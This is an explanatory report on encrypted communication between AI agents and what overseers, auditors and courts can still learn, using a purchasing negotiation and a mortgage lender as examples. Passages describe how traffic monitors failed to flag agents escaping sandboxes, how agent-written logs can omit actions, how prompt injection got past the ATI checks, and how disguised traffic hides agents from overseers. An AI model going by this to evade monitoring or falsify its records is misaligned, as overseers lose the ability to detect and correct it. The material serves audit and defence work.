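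McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025, and all their main results predate the fixes. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed defences, while other providers had declined or not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed reply. The researchers tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, one of the models that was hardest to protect:

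| Defence | Attack's score before | Attack's score after | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% | Leaves timing visible |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The reply appears in larger jumps |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in batches worked much better on most of the other models. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably makes the current attack impractical, though a better attack might change that.

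Agents leave more distinctive traces than chatbots because they pause to use tools and send back files. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents. Their system, AgentPrint, was about 87% accurate at identifying the agent and 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of work it was doing. An agent that makes images, for example, sends a little text, pauses and then sends a large burst of data.

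AgentPrint also predicted people's occupations from the agents they used. The right occupational group, out of 12, was among its top three predictions for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real ones. Three random guesses would include the right group about a quarter of the time.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the housings negotiation, because bargaining was one of the ten tasks it covered. The researchers recorded the encrypted traffic between teams of two to five agents and their language model. From the whole team's traffic, their software identified the task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. From one agent's traffic, it identified the task 66.5% of the time when the agents talked to each other directly and 78% when a central planner coordinated them.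 Without any information about size, it could still identify the task from the rhythm of the traffic more than half the time.

The observer in that experiment had an easier job than a real observer would, because it knew that the task was one of ten and had labelled examples of each. When the researchers trained the software on one way of organising the agents and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

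These results apply less directly to the hosting company. An agent normally sends an offer as one complete message, so the hosting company sees a single length at the relay, while the internet provider sees hundreds of small pieces. None of the three studies measured encrypted messages between agents at a relay. However, if the hosting company also rented out the machine that runs the purchasing agent, it would see the small pieces too.

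### What it costs to hide size and timing

Even the length of a single message can reveal something about its content. Suppose the sales agent's acceptances are always 180 bytes long and its refusals 240. The hosting company can then tell which one it has delivered. If the agent pads both to 256 bytes before encrypting them, the company can't tell them apart by length.

The number of possible lengths limits how much an operator can learn from a message's length. If a message can have any length from 1 to 8,192 bytes, its length can reveal up to 13 bits, because 8,192 = 2^13. This is equivalent to the answers to 13 yes-or-no questions. If the agent always pads messages to one of eight sizes, the length can reveal at most 3 bits, because 8 = 2^3.

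The cost depends on which sizes the agent uses. The last column assumes that every length is equally common:

| Padding | Most that one length can reveal | A 200-byte offer becomes | Extra traffic overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 bits | 200 bytes | None |
| Eight sizes that double: 64, 128, 256 and so on to 8,192 | 3 bits | 256 bytes | 33% |
| Eight evenly spaced sizes: 1,024, 2,048 and so on to 8,192 | 3 bits | 1,024 bytes | 12.5% |
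| Always 8,192 bytes | 0 bits | 8,192 bytes | 100% |

The evenly spaced sizes add less padding overall, but most business messages are short, so the doubling sizes would probably add less in practice. With eight sizes, each message could still reveal up to three bits, so a negotiation of 20 messages could reveal up to 60. Neither AgentMesh nor Chapman requires padding.

Padding can hide the size of messages, but it leaves their timing visible. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), which reviews defences for web browsing, describes how attackers used timing to defeat a defence that hid only size, and size to defeat one that hid only timing. Sending data at a fixed rate can hide both, but one such scheme more than doubled the traffic.

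That adds a lot of overhead for web pages, but two agents that negotiate for days can easily tolerate it. If the purchasing agent sent the supplier one 8,192-byte message every ten minutes, using a dummy whenever it had nothing to say, it would send 144 messages a day, or about 1.2 megabytes. A real offer would wait up to ten minutes. The hosting company would still know that the two companies were in contact, but not when they were bargaining. A foundry could hide which customers it was dealing with by sending the same kind of stream to all 40 of them, for a total of about 47 megabytes a day.

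### Who sees what in the housings purchase

The table assumes that the agents encrypt their messages end to end, use TLS on every connection and add no padding or dummy messages.

| Party | Content | Identities | Timing | Volume | Declared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosting company, with AgentMesh | Only what the knock and the reply to it contain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the knock |
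| Hosting company, with Chapman's protocol | No | Yes, including the members of a group | Yes | Yes | No |
| AgentMesh registry's operator | No | Who asked for whose keys | When they asked | No | No, but it knows what each agent says it can do |
| Model provider | Whatever its customer's agent sends to the model | Its customer, and anyone the prompts name | When the agent calls the model | Length of prompts and replies | If the prompts mention it |
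| Manufacturer's internet provider | No | The manufacturer, the hosting company and the model provider, but not the supplier | Yes | Yes | No, but it may be able to guess the type of task |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the two companies hand over | From the companies or the hosting company | From the same sources | From the same sources | From the companies, or from the hosting company if it kept the knock |

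### What an overseer can do with metadata

The hosting company can limit how many messages an agent sends. If an agent that normally sends 20 messages a day sends 5,000 in an hour, the company can slow it down at the relay without knowing why. The company can also use its graph of who contacts whom to spot an agent that has started writing to strangers. It can cut an agent off by refusing to deliver its messages, and the registry can remove the agent's entry. These methods all work equally well on encrypted traffic.

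An operator can learn less from traffic patterns if the agents disguise them. An agent that sends every customer one message every ten minutes never appears to speed up or contact anyone unusual. Companies that want their hosting company to watch for such signs would have to agree not to disguise their traffic, or to disguise only the message sizes.

Metadata is much less useful for deciding whether an agent is doing something wrong. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the network traffic from 3,114 agent runs, including calls to a model and to websites. They then tested whether 13 existing methods could tell malicious runs from harmless ones without reading any content. All 13 were more than 90% accurate. But the test set had 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones, so calling every run harmless would also have been about 90% accurate. Seven of the methods caught fewer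 than half of the malicious runs.

Detection depended heavily on the type of attack. Four of the methods caught nearly every attempt to break into a website, because scanning a site produces unusual traffic. The same four caught none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox, because that traffic looked like ordinary programming.

Some methods did much better. One caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and raised only two false alarms. But if one run in 1,000 were malicious, which may be closer to what a company would face, the same error rates would produce about 12 false alarms for every malicious run caught. Network traffic analysis also gives only a probability and can't trace the behaviour to a particular program or user (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026).

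A relay can learn even less, because it doesn't see the agents' calls to models or websites. It can't tell whether the supplier has the capacity it promised, or whether a malicious message led the purchasing agent to order twice as many housings as it needed. Message lengths don't reveal the three foundries' rising prices any more than the contact graph does, because an offer of €46 is as long as an offer of €41.

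## Whether the remaining records are enough for an audit

Metadata might show an auditor that the manufacturer and the supplier exchanged 22 messages in March, but not what they agreed. If the node holds only ciphertext, the two companies have the only readable records, and either may have lost some or have a reason to hide them.

The auditor should settle the exact question before opening any logs. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies four things: the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our purchasing agent is under control" specifies none of these. The manufacturer could instead claim that "a manager approved every order above €400,000 that the agent placed in March", which can be checked if the manufacturer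 also names the logs and agrees how to judge them.

Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. If the agent certainly placed an order and a complete log of approvals has no matching entry, that one order contradicts the claim that all the agent's orders were approved, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that no order is missing from the records.

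### Entries that never reached the log

A signature on a log entry shows who wrote it, but not whether the company kept every entry. Numbering the entries and linking them by their hashes, as FOKS does with changes to a team's membership, helps to expose gaps. Suppose the supplier's log contains these entries, all signed:

- Entry 17: offered 10,000 housings at €41.
- Entry 18: promised to pay €5,000 for each week of delay.
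- Entry 19: received the manufacturer's acceptance.

The housings arrive three weeks late, and the supplier wants to remove entry 18 from the log. If it simply deletes the entry, the numbers jump from 17 to 19, and entry 19 still contains the deleted entry's hash. But the supplier has the signing key, so it can renumber entry 19, the acceptance, as entry 18, link it to entry 17 and sign it again, producing a log that passes every check.

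To fix this, each company can hold evidence of the other's log. Every signed message can include the number and hash of the sender's latest log entry, and the recipient keeps the message as a receipt. When the supplier's sales agent confirms the order, its message includes the number and hash of entry 19, the latest in the supplier's log. If the supplier later changes the earlier entries, its log will no longer match the hash it signed.

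| What the supplier does | Do its own linked entries expose it? | Do the manufacturer's receipts expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes entry 18 and leaves the rest alone | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes entry 18, then renumbers and re-signs what follows | No | Yes |
| Cuts off everything after entry 17 | No | Yes, because a receipt mentions entry 19 |
| Never logs the promise | No | Yes, because the manufacturer has the signed promise |
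| Never logs that its agent opened a rival's stolen price list | No | No |

The last row is the hardest case, because the agent's action produced no message to the manufacturer. Zhao proves that no method of checking the supplier's own log can solve it. The agent may have done only what the log for March contains, or it may also have opened the price list and left that out. The log is the same either way, so an auditor who relies on it and declares the agent innocent would be wrong in the second case. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only the entries that someone wrote.

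An auditor needs a record that the agent and the team running it don't write, such as the access log of the server that stores the price list. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which the software running an agent kept a hash-chained log of its own activity. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. Checking the chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

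Even an independent log may not identify who acted. In a hypothetical teaching example from Zhao, a company's mail gateway delivered four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed and intact log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which until another record shows what program sent it. The manufacturer can avoid this problem by giving its purchasing agent an account that no employee uses.

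### When both companies delete the same message

Receipts work because the two companies usually want different things. But suppose both want to hide a message from a competition authority because the supplier revealed in it what it charges one of the manufacturer's rivals. Each company can remove the message from its log, rebuild the chain and sign new receipts for the other. Together they have all the keys, so the altered logs will match.

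A third party has to hold something the companies can't replace. One option is for each company to send the latest hash of its log to an outside auditor every evening. The hash reveals nothing about the log's content, but if the companies rewrite Monday's entries on Friday, the log will no longer match the hash the auditor received on Monday. The companies can still hide a message if they agree to do so before Monday evening.

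The hosting company can help an auditor find missing messages, even though it can't read any. If its relay recorded 22 deliveries and both organisations' logs contain 21 messages, the auditor can tell that one is missing, when it passed through the relay and its size. The counters that Namavari and Ristenpart add to message franking could also show where it belongs in the conversation. The relay would have to keep its delivery records for as long as an audit might take, so a thief who broke in would find more metadata.

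Neither remedy works if the managers make their deal by telephone, or if the agents use another relay the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor would then have to look for the effects of the deal in other parties' records, such as bank transfers and the carrier's delivery notes.

### One mortgage, four logs

Complete logs can still be hard to use if nobody can match them to one another. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a similar problem with the screens on which people approve agents' actions. When one agent's work triggers another's, each agent's screen shows only its own tools, and no single view shows the whole sequence. Separate logs can likewise prevent an auditor from seeing the whole sequence.

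A mortgage lender might have four agents, each of which keeps its log in its own database. One agent checks the applicant's income, another values the house, a third assesses the credit history and a fourth makes the decision. The fourth agent rejects an application at 14:05, one of 300 the lender handles that afternoon. The valuation agent's log has several entries from around that time, two of them for the same street. The auditor can guess which valuation the decision used, but the databases' clocks may differ by a few seconds, and the agent may have valued the house twice. Even if all four logs are complete and nobody has falsified them, the auditor still can't explain to the applicant why the lender said no.

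*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes the same problem in a real deployment at a financial institution. The institution's logs of its agents' tool calls were good enough for fixing bugs, but did not contain the case number that identified each customer's application. Auditors who started from a rejected application couldn't reliably find the documents and policy checks behind it. After the institution required every tool call to include the case number, its auditors could rebuild the full series of calls for any case. To make this change, it had to update every tool that had no place for the number.

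A single institution can impose such a rule on all its tools, whereas the companies in a federation have to agree on one. For the housings, the agents could choose an order number in their first encrypted message. Each log entry would then contain that number and a reference to whatever prompted the action:

| Log | Entry | Order | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | M-88: requested 10,000 housings | H-204 | The procurement manager's instruction |
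| Supplier | S-17: offered them at €41 | H-204 | M-88 |
| Carrier | C-5: quoted delivery by 17 March | H-204 | S-17 |
| Manufacturer | M-93: accepted the offer and the delivery date | H-204 | S-17 and C-5 |

An auditor can start at M-93 and use the last column to work backwards to the manager's instruction. The order number alone would gather the four entries without showing how one led to another. Ordinary software should fill in the last column, because a language model might name the wrong entry.

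The order number belongs inside the encrypted part of each message. If the agents put it in the address, the hosting company could follow the order from the first request to the carrier, including messages it could not otherwise connect.

Designers sometimes keep a system's logs apart on purpose. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity scheme for agents in China that splits the information linking an agent to its owner between two agencies. One agency logs which agent's reference it handed over and on what authority, and the other logs which reference it resolved to a person. No single body can combine the two logs, which protects the owner's privacy but also prevents a complete audit. The paper suggests that an oversight body could have the power, under legal safeguards, to demand and compare both logs. If four different companies ran the mortgage agents, they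 could likewise give an auditor the right to match their logs for one disputed application at a time.

### Accurate entries that hide the cause

Suppose a message with a planted instruction leads the purchasing agent to order 20,000 housings instead of 10,000. The log correctly records that the manufacturer's genuine agent, running the approved model, placed an order for 20,000. An auditor who reads only that entry would see nothing wrong.

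Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested how far automatic checks can prevent such incidents. ATI is a layer of ordinary software that checks requests between organisations' agents:

1. It verifies the signature of the agent that sent the request.
2. It checks a certificate, which is a signed statement from the agent's organisation vouching for the agent's key.
3. It compares the running model, tools and instructions with the approved versions.
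4. It applies fixed rules whenever the agent reads from or writes to a database, such as refusing any write that another organisation requested.
5. It records each permitted action in a signed, hash-chained log.

The researchers simulated a federation of eight universities and ran the attack tests on two of them. They wrote 14 attack scenarios, gave each one five wordings, and ran every wording three times on each of five older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Without ATI, the models stopped 43% of the attacks by refusing to cooperate. With all the checks on, 84% of the attacks were stopped. Ordinary tasks succeeded 92% of the time with the checks and 91% without them, and the checks took less than a thousandth of a second per request.

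| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's own instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits an approval that the agent has already processed | 15% | 75% |
| One university tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
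| A document contains a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

ATI did best where software could compare something with a known correct value, such as a key or an approved model. It stopped only some of the resubmitted approvals because its rule looks for a transaction number, which some models left out. Hidden instructions got past it because the request came from a genuine agent with the right permissions. Newer models may refuse more of these instructions on their own. Two of the tested models never stopped this attack, while another stopped it 93% of the time.

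The overall figures are a little less certain than they look. Nguyen and Husain did not run three of the scenarios at every stage and inferred the missing values from how the checks work. In the 11 scenarios they ran at every stage, containment rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five models that judged whether each attack had succeeded were also being tested.

The log was useful against the attack that combined data from two offices. ATI can't block requests that combine data this way without also blocking legitimate work, so it flags them all for a person to review. The log also showed any change to an existing entry, but not the removal of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Receipts would make those removals detectable. The simulation did not test matching separate logs, because all eight universities wrote to one shared log.

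An auditor investigating the 20,000 housings would not find the most important evidence in ATI's log, which records the tool the agent used and a hash of the details but not the text the agent had read beforehand. The best remedy is to keep every message and document the agent received before it acted, so that the auditor can find the planted instruction. The manufacturer, unlike the hosting company, has this material in readable form.

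Logged approvals can mislead in a similar way. In Zhao's example, a company requires a person to approve each external email that has an attachment. The agent's chat window records that an employee confirmed one such email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. Zhao counts this as a violation because the agent's software wrote the only evidence that anyone had approved the email.

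A separate system should therefore record each approval with the details that matter, which for an order are the supplier, quantity and price. If the record showed only that the procurement manager approved "an order from the foundry", an auditor couldn't tell whether she had approved 10,000 housings or 20,000. Zhao lets one approval cover a batch of actions, which may be better than asking a busy manager to approve each one. Either way, the record can't show whether she understood what she was approving.

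Keeping the messages isn't enough for every audit. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that an auditor who reads only an agent's messages can't in general certify that they leak nothing private.

### Records that nobody can open

With forward secrecy, once the agents have deleted a message key, neither an auditor nor an attacker can read the old ciphertext on the node. To keep the message available for audit, the companies have to save a readable copy, or encrypt one under an archive key, while the agent still has the message decrypted.

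The supplier's signature stays useful much longer. Because an agent's name in Chapman's protocol contains its public key, anyone can check a signed offer even after the supplier has shut down its service, but the auditor needs the text of the offer to do so.

Another of Chapman's rules makes it awkward to keep that text. A recipient must not keep a signed object past its expiry time unless a separate legal duty requires it, and the same field sets how long the recipient may act on the object. If the supplier makes an offer valid for a week, the manufacturer should delete it after a week, even though a dispute over late delivery might begin two months later. The protocol would suit business records better if it had separate dates for the end of an offer and its deletion. Until then, the companies could record the agreed terms in a separate signed object that expires only when the period for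 legal claims is over.

Some of the manufacturer's records may be unreadable from the start. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and this text can influence what the agent does next. OpenAI's API reference describes an option that returns the reasoning in encrypted form, meant for customers whose conversations OpenAI does not store. The manufacturer's software stores the encrypted block and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, this improves the model's performance and lowers the cost, so a company has good reason to keep these blocks.

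An auditor examining the manufacturer's files would find a block of ciphertext where the agent weighed the offer against its €45 ceiling. OpenAI's systems can decrypt the block, but under this arrangement only the manufacturer keeps it, so the auditor would need help from both companies.

Long negotiations can leave another gap in the records. OpenAI's software can compact a conversation that has become too long, replacing part of it with a shorter version. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample response in which the user's request is still readable but the compacted item is encrypted. If the purchasing agent negotiated for two weeks and kept only the compacted history, the manufacturer could no longer read part of its own negotiation.

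The manufacturer can avoid losing records during compaction by saving every message, tool call and result beforehand. It can also have the agent write a short explanation of each commitment, or run a model on its own servers and store the reasoning in plain text. Explanations and reasoning are weaker evidence than messages, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal why it acted. For most disputes, an auditor can manage without the reasoning if the log shows what the agent knew and what it did.

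### Which logs European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 will require human oversight by people who can understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. An amendment in July 2026 changed when these duties start. Zhao reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

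Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does. Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the mortgage agents would probably fall under these rules. Buying steel housings is not on the list, so the manufacturer may have no duty under Article 12. Its auditor would then have to rely on the contract with the supplier and on ordinary rules about business records.

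The Act doesn't settle the problems with missing and scattered records either. Zhao points out that Article 12 requires a system to allow logging but does not specify which records would prove a given claim or who should write them. A lender could log every action of its four agents and still be unable to show which valuation led to a rejection. A log of approvals is also poor evidence of compliance with Article 14, because it records that somebody clicked a button without showing whether they understood the system or resisted automation bias.

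End-to-end encryption between agents is compatible with these duties because a company can log an agent's actions on the machine where the agent decrypts its messages. Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, generally requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the 90-day default in Microsoft's audit specification would be too short.

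Data protection law, however, limits how much personal data the logs can hold. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data only for specified purposes, hold no more of it than they need, and keep it no longer than necessary. The order for the housings contains little personal data beyond a few employees' names, but the mortgage logs contain people's incomes, debts and addresses. Copying all of the mortgage data into four permanent logs would be hard to justify.

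Deleting an applicant's data can also break a hash-chained log, because each entry depends on the one before it. The lender can avoid this by putting only a randomised commitment in the chain and storing the readable data separately. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the data and the random value, and the chain can still be verified. After that, an auditor can confirm that an entry existed, but not what it contained.

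The same restraint should apply to independent records. Zhao recommends that a second writer, such as a mail gateway, keep only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on access and retention. Nguyen and Husain warn that even certificates and logs without message content can reveal which organisations work together.

### What a court can get

If a court orders the hosting company to hand over the negotiation, the company can provide only ciphertext, metadata and any readable AgentMesh knocks that the relay kept. An order to stop deleting messages would only preserve more ciphertext. To read the offers, the court would need to go to the manufacturer, the supplier or someone they gave keys or copies to.

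An operator that can read its customers' data is in a much weaker position, as OpenAI found in 2025. The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing the company over its use of their articles, and a court had already ordered it to keep conversations that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the plaintiffs first asked for 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations. They then demanded 20 million, chosen at random from December 2022 to November 2024, to look for people using ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall. The company says it offered to search the sample for relevant conversations instead, but the plaintiffs refused.

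When OpenAI published this account in November 2025, it was holding the 20 million conversations in a separate system under a court order. It was also removing personal details from them and appealing. Most of the people who wrote them had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The demand did not include business customers or companies that use OpenAI's models through its API, so unlike the earlier order, it would not have covered a purchasing agent's prompts.

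The same announcement contained OpenAI's plan for client-side encryption of ChatGPT messages. According to Axios, chief executive Sam Altman had told reporters that August that encryption would probably start with temporary chats, but that there was no timetable. OpenAI does not appear to have launched the encryption by early December 2026. The closest new feature is Locked Chats, which hides chosen conversations behind a four-digit PIN to protect them from someone who picks up the user's phone. Mint's *ChatGPT adds locked chats feature with PIN and Face ID* (2026) dates the feature's announcement to 20 October 2026. Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN* notes that the feature is not end-to-end encryption and does not change how long OpenAI keeps conversations or what the law can require of the company.

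By default, OpenAI keeps business customers' API prompts and replies in abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their content out of these logs, and can combine it with Private Safety Processing, the automated monitoring system that OpenAI previewed in August. If OpenAI stores content under the customer's keys, its staff have no copy of those keys, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The current documentation also lists Private Retention, which keeps encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception implies that OpenAI can open these logs if a court orders it to.

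| Who receives the order | What it could probably produce about the housings negotiation |
|---|---|
| Hosting company | Metadata, any ciphertext it still has, and any readable knocks it kept |
| Manufacturer or supplier | Its readable log, signed offers, and any archive keys it holds |
| OpenAI, with default API settings | Up to 30 days of prompts and replies |
| OpenAI, with zero data retention | Usually no past prompts or replies |
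| Auditor with one share of an escrowed key | The share, which opens nothing alone |

A court that can't get the content from the hosting company has good reason to order the companies that ran the agents to produce it. In many countries, a company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records, and a court may penalise it if it doesn't. The manufacturer needs a way to suspend automatic deletion for one order without switching it off for every other customer. Suspending deletion protects only the copies that still exist. If the agents deleted the message keys in March and nobody saved the text, nobody could recover the offers in June, even under a court order.
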